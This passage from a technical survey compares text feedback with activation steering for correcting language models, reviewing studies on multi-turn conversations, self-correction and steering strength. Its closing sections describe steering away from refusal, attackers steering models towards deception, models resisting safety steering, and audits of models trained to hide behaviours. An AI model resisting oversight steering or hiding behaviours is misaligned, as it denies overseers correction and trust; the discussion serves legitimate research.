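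Feedback in the text partly makes up for the one-way flow through the layers, because every layer can use a conclusion that the user has written down.

### What new tokens can and cannot change

The stored keys and values of the question and the wrong answer stay as they were, so new tokens can only weigh the old text against the new. Suppose that in one attention head the wrong answer appears at $n$ tokens, each with a matching score of $a$, and the correction appears at one token with a score of $c$. Of the weight these tokens receive together, the correction gets

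$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+n\,e^{a}} .$$

If the scores are equal and the wrong answer appears four times, the correction gets 20% of the attention weight. If its score is 3 points higher, it gets 83%. The weight on the wrong answer can become very small but never zero, and later layers can subtract what it still contributes. So the architecture allows a model to disregard its earlier answer almost completely, though not to erase it. How much a model disregards the answer depends on what it has learned.

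The alternative is to restart in an empty context, with the correction included in the question. The context then contains no keys or values from the wrong answer, and the model can attend to the correction as it processes the rest of the question. But a restart also discards any useful work in the earlier reply.

Behavioural experiments can narrow down the cause of a failure, though they don't show what happens inside the model. Rewording a prompt or fine-tuning a model leaves its architecture unchanged, so if either one removes a failure, the architecture did not make it inevitable. A failure that remains may still come from training, or the task may be too hard.

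### Near-ideal feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback. Each new prompt contained the question, all the earlier answers and all the feedback.

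Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds of feedback and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by acting on all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8%. Detailed feedback still helped, raising Maverick's accuracy on AIME to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when told only that its answer was wrong.

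Another model classified the errors that the two Claude versions still made after ten rounds. On four benchmarks, it attributed 63 to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to act on clear and accurate feedback. That category can include errors caused by a lack of skill, since a model may accept the feedback and still get the calculation wrong. No model exceeded 20% accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, which looks more like inability than attachment to an old answer.

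On multiple-choice questions, models also often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though trying the others would eventually have led to the right one. Jiang and colleagues therefore had two Llama 4 models generate 25 answers per round and discarded any that the model had already given. Accuracy improved but still fell short of the target, so repetition explains only part of the problem. Confidence in the first answer, familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not explain it, and different models got stuck on different questions.

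The experiment doesn't show how much the old answers contributed, because they stayed in the prompt throughout. Giving the same feedback in a new prompt without those answers would separate their influence from the difficulty of the question.

Feedback works better on more ordinary requests. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how often models repaired flawed replies with and without a user's comment. On naturally occurring flaws, a large model succeeded in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For a small model, the rates were 53% and 26%.

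### The same error in a user's message and in the model's reply

In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. This claim no longer holds in general, but a later experiment helps explain why it held for models at the time.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. After the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", for example, the sentence "The answer is 3" appeared either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The blind spot is the share of its correcting ability that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

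$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user's message})} .$$

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its correction rate. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

The influence of cached text can't explain this gap, because the cache contains the same wrong words in both versions. The versions differ in the markers that show who is speaking. In the second, the model is also partway through a reply, which it can end.

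Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B can run with its reasoning mode on or off, using the same weights. With reasoning off, it recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as the 84.3% it achieved with reasoning on.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In datasets commonly used to train chat models, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets of reasoning text, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. The test questions were mathematical but almost none of these examples were, so the model probably learned to check its work rather than learning more mathematics.

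But these errors were planted, and many were obvious. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these. They may not have known the right answer in the other cases, and adding "Wait" can't give them knowledge they lack.

### Reasoning that begins with the wrong problem

Reasoning models have learned to write "wait" and check their work, but they can still check the wrong thing. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, wrote the start of the reasoning for DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. The inserted text either solved an unrelated question, solved a slightly altered version of the right one, or made errors on the right one.

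When asked directly, the larger models nearly always recognised that reasoning about an unrelated question was unhelpful. They recovered much less often when the same text was inserted at the start of their own reasoning. In the worst case, inserted text reduced a model's accuracy by 92% from its normal level. The researchers read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model after short unrelated openings. In 28 of them, the model continued the unrelated reasoning. It stopped to check itself in 29 of the 30, but only checked a step within that reasoning.

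Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most when the inserted text contained a wrong solution or a complete solution to the altered question. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points, but reached at most about half its normal level. An instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

In these models, unlike Tsui's, a small change of wording was not enough, but that doesn't make architecture the likely cause. After short unrelated openings, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar trend. If a lack of depth prevented recovery, larger models with more layers should have done better. The cause may again be the training data, because reasoning text normally starts with the right question and so has few examples of a writer noticing that they are solving the wrong one.

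Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested a more realistic case, in which a correction arrives while the model is still reasoning. They gave models an altered problem, stopped them partway through and inserted an update that restored the original version. When the update came late, accuracy fell by up to 60%. In roughly 80% of these errors, the model had doubted the update and continued with the altered problem.

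The researchers then added a short statement, in the model's own voice, that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced it on AIME and on programming tasks. A paraphrase of the statement worked about equally well. On the easier problems, then, the loss was caused by the prompt format, which placed the update inside the model's own reasoning, where it could easily look like the model's own mistake.

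Continuing can also require much less reasoning than restarting. If a correction arrives when 90% of the reasoning is done, restarting makes the total about 190% of the original length. With the added passage, GPT-OSS-20B never needed more than 110% of the original length on programming tasks, even after late updates, and its accuracy hardly depended on when the update arrived. It could evidently reuse much of its earlier work.

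### Tasks spread over several turns

In ordinary conversations, a correction is often a detail that the user hadn't mentioned. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and in later messages reveals how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A model that answers early has to guess these details and then revise its answer as they arrive.

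Across 15 models and six types of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording did not cause the drop. When the pieces were spread over several messages, models tended to propose complete solutions too early and then rely on them too much.

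Ability fell much less than consistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs of the same task more than doubled. A model that failed in one conversation could therefore often solve the same task in another, which is one reason restarting helps.

Laban and colleagues also compared appending with restarting fairly directly. In one version, the user restated all the details in a final message at the end of the conversation. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

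| How the model received the details | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| As a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Over several turns, then all restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating the details recovered about half of the loss. The last message then contained everything in the one-message version, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come from the earlier conversation, which was still in the context. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then take that summary to a new chat.

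### How far the problem persists in 2026

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted four of these tasks and tested newer models. The table compares two of these models with GPT-4.1 from the 2025 study. Each cell gives accuracy with one message, then with several turns.

| Task | GPT-4.1 (2025) | GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
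| Writing code | 97% → 73% | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% |
| Database queries | 93% → 46% | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% |
| Calling software tools | 95% → 63% | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% |
| Mathematics | 92% → 71% | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% |

The 2026 test was stricter because it scored only the final reply, while the 2025 conversations ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. Even so, the newer models lost much less in coding, though their losses on the other tasks were still large. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in agentic coding, where a model works through many steps with tools, may have made the newer models more robust.

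Some of these losses may come from the test itself. Five of the eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 database questions right. Models this different are unlikely to get lost equally often, so it seems more likely that many of the split questions leave something unclear, such as the expected form of the final answer. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used a simpler kind of fine-tuning, which raised Gemma 4's multi-turn accuracy on tool calls from 40% to 85%, perhaps partly by teaching it the required format.

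None of these experiments let a model run its code and read the error messages. They may therefore underestimate how well current agents recover, since a failed test gives the model specific feedback from outside its own reply.

Chen and colleagues also had the user propose a change to one detail and then accept or reject it. An accepted change lowered accuracy by 5.6 points compared with the unchanged conversation. Two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so most of the drop was not specific to the correction.

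A rejected change lowered accuracy more, by 8.1 points, although the model only had to carry on as before. In about 60% of the new errors, the final reply contained the rejected detail. The models seem to treat a detail as valid because someone mentioned it. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points when the question, the proposal and the rejection were all in one message. The model had not yet given an answer that it could stick to, so at least part of the problem is telling which parts of the text still apply.

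A model's own earlier replies can make correction harder by repeating details that have since changed. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that after several price revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a price that the user had already replaced. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 handled the revisions more reliably.

Training can remove much of the multi-turn loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method in which models teach themselves to handle split instructions as well as complete ones. It closed 75 to 100% of the gap on mathematics problems, although the smallest model lost some of its single-message accuracy. The trained models have the same layers, causal mask and cache as before, so the architecture can't have made most of that gap unavoidable. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the loss to models misreading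 users' intentions rather than to a lack of ability.

### What happens when the earlier replies disappear

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much a model's own words influence its later replies. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, they replayed 2,973 split conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final reply again.

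On tasks scored as right or wrong, this turned 50.9% of the failures into successes, but also 14.7% of the successes into failures. Because there were more than twice as many successes as failures, the net gain was small. Across all tasks, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of what the models had lost by receiving the task in pieces. Some of the improvements may also be due to chance, because when Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most effective single-reply replacements, 28% did not have the same kind of effect every time.

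A shorter context doesn't explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, filler as long as the original replies raised scores by 0.068, and the single word raised them by 0.069.

The average also combines opposite effects. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.22 on tool calls but lowered them by 0.13 on code, where earlier drafts probably contain work worth keeping. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building web pages through conversation, also found mixed results. GPT-4o did better over several turns, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did better with everything in one message.

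Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations in which splitting the task had clearly hurt the result, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, there was at least one reply whose removal alone improved the outcome. But most removals made no difference, and about one in ten made the outcome worse. A reply's recency barely predicted whether removing it would help, so deleting the oldest or newest replies would not reliably substitute for a restart.

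## Correction by steering activations

Activation steering corrects a model without adding any text. In the Tampa example, an experimenter could add a vector that favours capital cities over states while Gemma is still computing its answer. Later layers may use this vector, shrink it or be unaffected by it. The outcome depends on the vector's direction and strength, the layers and tokens where the experimenter adds it, and how long the steering lasts.

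### Choosing a direction

The vector is usually the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, but experimenters also use sparse features or train a network to predict a suitable vector. More than one direction may work. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering Qwen3-4B towards the style of particular scientific authors. Vectors computed from averages and vectors predicted by a trained network were nearly perpendicular, yet they produced about equally good imitations.

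A vector can also change the answer without changing the information the model computes with. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first built a case where an edit does change that information. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after each move. They then edited part of the internal vector at the last written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. This shows that later layers don't always restore what the text supports.

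Ordinary steering vectors gave different results. Shih and colleagues gave a Llama model English words with shuffled Spanish translations, such as "dog" with "gato" (cat). They then added a function vector, which is the average output of certain attention heads when the translations are correct. This shifted the scores towards the right translation 82% as much as replacing the states at every remaining layer with those from a correct prompt. For a Qwen model putting verbs into the past tense, the figure was 54%.

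But in Llama these vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own states on correct and shuffled prompts, and in Qwen they were 77 times as long. Scaled down to that natural size, they had less than 2% of the reference effect. Copying in the natural state at that one layer worked no better. In both models the edit was at an early layer, where the last token may not yet have held much information about the task, so a natural-sized change may have carried little of it. Still, the experiment shows that successful steering can require a change far larger than any the model would produce on its own.

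### Early, middle and late layers

Suppose again that a wrong token $a$ leads the right token $b$ by $m_L$ at the output. If an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ at the input to layer $\ell$, and each later update changes by $\Delta u_k$ in response, the lead changes by

$$\Delta m_L = \alpha\,(w_a-w_b)\cdot v + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1}(w_a-w_b)\cdot\Delta u_k .$$

The first term is the vector's direct effect on the scores, which is the same at every layer. The sum is the later layers' response. If the vector directly lowers the wrong answer's lead by 1 point, later layers might lower it by another 4 points or cancel 0.8 points of the reduction.

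A steering vector added at an early layer passes through many later layers that can amplify it or absorb it, as they absorbed injected concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. A vector added at a late layer mostly avoids absorption, but few layers remain to turn a general tendency, such as honesty, into suitable words. Popp and colleagues suggest that this trade-off explains why steering worked in the middle layers of their model, although they tested only two narrow bands of layers and the full stack.

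Shih and colleagues found that a steering vector lost its task-specific effect when they subtracted it a few layers after adding it. The effect survived only if they subtracted the vector late in the network, so earlier layers had not quickly converted it into a lasting internal state. A vector added near the top would have few layers left in which to act.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed sweep over layers, reported in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told Llama-3.3-70B to conceal its own mistakes, then steered it towards honesty at one of its 80 layers at a time. Honesty peaked around layer 26, at 62 to 77 points out of 100 depending on the method, and the text remained coherent. Compassion, which they tested after telling the model to be dismissive, peaked at layer 29. With the simplest method, strong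 steering beyond layer 30 made the text much less coherent.

Something other than a lack of remaining layers may explain that decline. Herbster and colleagues set the vector's length at each layer to the average distance between the model's honest and dishonest states, or between its compassionate and dismissive ones. If this distance grows with depth, as the length of the residual stream usually does, the same setting produces a larger push in later layers.

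Steering can fail at the middle layer but work at a later one. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B towards "Paris" on prompts whose answer was "London". Steering at the middle layer did nothing, while steering at a late layer redirected the answer. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, steering worked best for concepts that the logit lens could decode well at some layer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

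The equation can account for both results. A change to one factual word can come almost entirely from the direct effect, if the vector points from "London" towards "Paris" in the format that the output step reads. Steering towards honesty or an author's style depends on how later layers respond, because neither has a single output word. Steering at the middle layer may also have failed in Billa's test because attention had not yet brought the answer to the last token, which is probably why Rana's early moves failed too.

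The best layer also varies between models for the same behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports these layers for one steering method:

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |
| Sycophancy | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Refusal | 20 | 10 | 8 |

*Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose which layer to steer for each prompt. A failed test at one fixed layer is therefore weak evidence that a model resists correction.

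### Why too much strength makes the output incoherent

Normalisation limits how much later layers can write in response to a vector, but an experimenter can make the vector as long as they like. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the scores after steering as

$$y(\alpha) = \text{norm}\big(x + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W_U ,$$

where $x$ is the final stream without steering and $R(\alpha)$ is the total response of the later layers. They prove that $R$ stays bounded, so as $\alpha$ grows, the scores approach $\text{norm}(v)\,W_U$. Suppose $x$ has length 100 and the response can never exceed 50. A vector of length 20 could disappear, but one of length 2,000 would overwhelm both.

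Absorption therefore cannot stop a strong enough vector. But the limit does not contain $x$, so the model would predict the same words for any prompt and could not answer the question that the correction was meant to help with. With very strong steering towards "evil", the most likely next tokens included "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous".

Steering works only within a range of strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model and checked their predictions on eleven real models. As strength increases, the probability of most words related to the target concept rises, peaks and then falls as probability concentrates on a few words. The model's error on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength at first, so halving a weak push cuts the damage to about a quarter. The researchers suggest finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then choosing the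 most effective strength below it that keeps the damage within a fixed limit.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same trade-off in Qwen-2.5-7B. Stronger steering brought out the target concept more clearly, but beyond a certain point the model wrote less fluently and followed instructions less well. Moderate strengths gave the best overall results.

The effects of steering several layers add up in a similar way. The vectors that Popp and colleagues computed from averages were each about a third as long as the state they modified. If the vectors for layers 18 to 20 all pointed the same way and no layer opposed them, together they would move the state by about 85% of its length. When these three layers were steered, a classifier attributed 36% of the generated texts to the right author. Steering all 36 layers reduced the share to 2.5%, below the roughly 31% that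 the classifier achieves from topic alone.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a large fraction of an 80-layer model's layers likewise always made the output incoherent. But steering every layer doesn't have to cause incoherence. Popp and colleagues' trained network predicted vectors for all 36 layers at once and reached 35% accuracy, probably because training could adjust the strength at each layer. The text was still somewhat worse than when they steered only three layers.

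### Which tokens to steer, and for how long

The simplest method adds the same vector at every token, including those that need no correction. Herbster and colleagues tested two selective methods. One first measures a token's position $\rho$ along the honesty direction $\hat v$, which has length 1. If $\rho$ lies below the boundary $m$ between dishonest and honest states, the update is

$$x \to x + 2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,\hat v .$$

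With $\alpha=1$ and a boundary at 5, a token at 2 moves to 8, while a token at 6 doesn't move. Both selective methods preserved the model's general abilities better than uniform steering did. In conversations of five to ten turns, uniform steering also made the model repeat itself a lot, within and across replies, while the selective methods caused much less repetition.

Another option is to stop steering early. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered four models over a short span that began at the last token of the prompt. On five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to general abilities. It also worked when the models had to format a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

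Brief steering can have a lasting effect because later tokens attend to the altered states at the steered token. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for one attention head and under simplifying assumptions, altering an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. The first words generated under steering also stay in the text and influence what follows. But the model still attends to the original prompt, which can return it to its earlier behavior, as often happened when Hanna and Ameisen stopped steering just before the rhyme.

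A compromise is to steer strongly at first and then gradually weaken the steering. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that this reduces the repetition that constant steering causes.

### Recovery in the text while steering continues

If the steering vector is added again at every token, no single forward pass can remove it permanently. The model can still recover by writing that it has made a mistake and starting again. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested this with five models: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

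The researchers asked a model 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and added an unrelated sparse feature at every token it generated. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the first model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt.

In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model first discussed standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The second attempt scored 75, up from 0 for the first, although it included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

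With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 responses, and the new attempt was better in 3.8% of all responses. Each of the other models recovered this way in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses, so the recoveries were a rare reaction to steering. The count left out responses in which a model drifted back to the question without announcing it.

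The comparison between models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers also steered the models at different depths. They steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through its layers, which left 47 layers after the injection, and Llama-3.1-8B at 59%, which left about a dozen. They chose the earlier layer in the large model because it gave better results, and they suspect that the additional layers helped the model recover.

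They also looked for the cause of the restarts by comparing the model's activations on answers that matched their questions with its activations on shuffled answers. They found 26 sparse features this way and switched them off during steering. In a separate test, they instead added an instruction telling the model to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed it was drifting off topic.

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Recovered |
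|---|---|---|
| No further change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features lowered the rate of restarts by 25%, while removing similar random features did not. The selected features contribute to restarting, but most restarts don't depend on them. About half of them were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so they are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

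The instruction raised the rate of restarts more than fourfold, but only about half of the restarts improved the answer, as before. After fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B also restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Two controls for the recovery

A model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or only because it reads its own irrelevant text. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers started an unsteered model's replies with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses.

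The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the same model restarted in only 2 to 3% of responses to the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped. (These rates are lower than the overall 7.4% because the comparison required long off-topic passages, which excluded early restarts.)

The model therefore seems to notice the error largely from the text it has written, and it does not need to detect the added vector. Continued steering makes a successful restart less likely. The model corrects the error in later tokens, as models do when they find errors in their written reasoning.

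The researchers used a second control to test whether the text a model has just written is enough to keep it on topic after a restart, despite continued steering, since a few relevant sentences make more relevant sentences likely. In 447 episodes, they compared the text after a restart with what the steered model wrote after a relevant passage of the same length, taken from an unsteered response. They scored all texts on a separate relevance scale.

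The steered model averaged 8.7 points without such a passage. The matched passage raised the score to 30.4, and the natural text after a restart scored 54.5. Relevant text therefore accounted for about half the improvement. The researchers suggest that the rest may come from the particular wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that oppose the steering.

Selection could also explain part of the remaining half. The researchers defined these episodes as ones in which the second attempt was better, so the natural texts were all successes, while the continuations after a matched passage were new attempts that could still fail. A fairer test would let the steered model continue several times from just after the restart phrase and average all the results.

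The effect does not depend on sparse features. When steered with vectors derived from Wikipedia articles instead, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 responses.

### Variation across models and sizes

Steering that works well in one model often fails in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method adds function vectors to the model's states. Another replaces a state with a task vector, which is a state taken from a prompt that contains worked examples. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse, even though the researchers searched over all layers and, for function vectors, over strengths from 0.5 to 64.

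The third method, DoLa, favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. On a truthfulness test, it raised one score from 0.41 to 0.52 in the original Llama 7B but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the failures to DoLa's assumption that facts emerge gradually over the layers. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers became likely at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

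The evidence on how model size affects steering is mixed. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered three Llama 2 models towards or away from refusing harmful requests. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers and had less effect in the larger models. The researchers suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it.

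The curve that Ali and colleagues fitted gives this explanation little support. It puts the peak effect at 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. Nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models, which have 32 and 40 layers, even though the largest has 80. The curve also has three adjustable values and was fitted to only three models. They did not try stronger vectors in the larger models, which may be all those models needed.

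More recent studies disagree about how model size affects steering. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave better results than a 32-billion-parameter one in 14 of 16 configurations, 8 of them by a statistically significant margin. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found no detectable trend in Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, and steering still had a significant effect in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the older Pythia family, Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts in the smallest model and 9 in the largest, with no further gain above 2.8 billion parameters.

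These studies tested different behaviours and measured success differently, and a larger model may differ in training as well as in depth, so their results don't support the claim that more layers generally make a model harder to steer.

### Side effects on style and discourse

Even when steering produces the intended behaviour, it often changes other properties of the text. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They steered behaviours such as preferring an immediate reward and scored 15 such properties, including formality, use of evidence and repetition.

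Steering significantly changed the measured property in 86% of 495 tests, one for each combination of model, behaviour and property. It increased ambiguity in 94% of the ambiguity tests and contradiction in 91% of the contradiction tests. Formality and the use of evidence fell more often than they rose. Perplexity, a common check on steered text, was only weakly to moderately related to these changes, so a steered text can pass that check and still contradict itself more.

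The side effects of steering become part of the context. If steering fixes one answer but introduces a contradiction, later tokens can attend to that contradiction even after the steering ends.

Adarsh and colleagues then added a second vector to reverse one side effect at a time. They tested only answers in which steering had moved a property from one extreme to the other. The second vector restored the property's original level in 78% of these cases, and the model kept the intended preference in about 93%. Repetition was the hardest side effect to reverse, with a success rate of 48%. In practice, a user would first have to find out which side effect had occurred.

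The size of the side effects also depends on the method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested two models and found that methods that train the intervention tend to balance effectiveness and side effects better than methods that require no training.

### Resistance to helpful and harmful steering

Resistance can protect a model from an attacker who steers its activations to make it deceptive, but it can also obstruct an operator who steers the model towards honesty. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* points out that the model cannot distinguish the attacker's steering from the operator's. The instruction to get back on track has the same problem, since it could help the model counteract either an attacker's vector or a safeguard.

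So far, resistance to steering seems limited. Herbster and colleagues used steering to substantially restore honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, the model that recovered most often from irrelevant features. They also steered models that other researchers had trained to hide certain behaviours, which doubled the rate at which an audit discovered those behaviours.

Whether the direction is concrete or abstract may explain this. The experiments on recovery used concrete features, such as body positions, because models rarely detect anything abnormal in the effects of abstract ones. Honesty is abstract, so steering towards it may trigger few restarts. But deception is equally abstract, so a vector for it might also escape correction.

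Models can also resist steering more in one direction than in the other. In all three Llama 2 models, Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. They suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room to increase it. If so, the harmful intervention, steering away from refusal, would be easier even if no mechanism opposed steering towards it.

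## Feedback and steering compared

A user's objection to "Florida" and a steering vector towards capital cities affect Gemma's choice of next tokens through different mechanisms, but either can correct the model only by making the wrong answer less likely relative to the alternatives.

| | Feedback in the text | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| States it can change | Those at the new tokens and at all later ones | Those at the chosen layers and tokens, then higher layers and later tokens |
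| Depth at which it enters | Layer 0, so every layer can use it | The chosen layer; lower layers get it only through words written afterwards |
| How long it lasts | As long as the text stays in the context | While the vector is active, then through altered states in the cache and text written under its influence |
| What it must overcome | The earlier answer, which later tokens can still attend to | The wrong answer's lead, absorption by later layers and the original prompt |
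| Typical failure | A fluent reply that keeps the old answer | No visible effect or, with a stronger vector, incoherent text |

Text also works by changing activations, so its effects can be measured in the same way as those of steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same response through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector at every token.

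When Heyman and Vandeputte added such a constant vector at one layer, the steered activations there were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. In later layers, the steered activations became the closer of the two. Heyman and Vandeputte describe this as the model partly reverting to its default behaviour. But the later layers can't have simply erased the vector, because then the steered activations would have ended up no closer to the prompted ones than the unsteered activations.

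A single vector is probably a poor substitute for a whole sentence of feedback. Zhu and Zhu proved that steering one token can match the effect of an added word in one attention head, but they found that the match in OLMo 3 7B generally became less accurate as the prompt grew longer.

### Adding feedback and steering in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put both routes on one scale. The log-odds of an answer with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Zero means an even chance, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after reading a text equal the log-odds before it (the prior) plus the evidence in the text. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering shifts a model's prior for a concept, while examples in the context add evidence for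 it:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the model's starting point, $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ is the effect of each unit of steering. $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ sets how much evidence they provide, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes each additional example count for less than the one before.

Suppose the right answer starts with log-odds of −4, a probability of 1.8%. Feedback that adds 3 raises the log-odds to −1, or 27%. Steering that adds 2 instead raises them to −2, or 12%. Neither alone makes the right answer more likely than not, but together they raise the log-odds to +1, or 73%.

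Now suppose the feedback is already in the text and an experimenter slowly increases the steering from 0 to 2 points. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the answer stays wrong until the steering reaches 1 point, then flips. The log-odds rise steadily throughout, but someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had been locked in and was suddenly released. Probabilities also hide some of this progress, because raising the log-odds from −4 to −2 adds only 10 percentage points, while raising them from −1 to +1 adds 46. For the same reason, the output did not visibly change when Jacopin's contrary feature halved the lead of "around".

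Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the answer flips:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b+a\,m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

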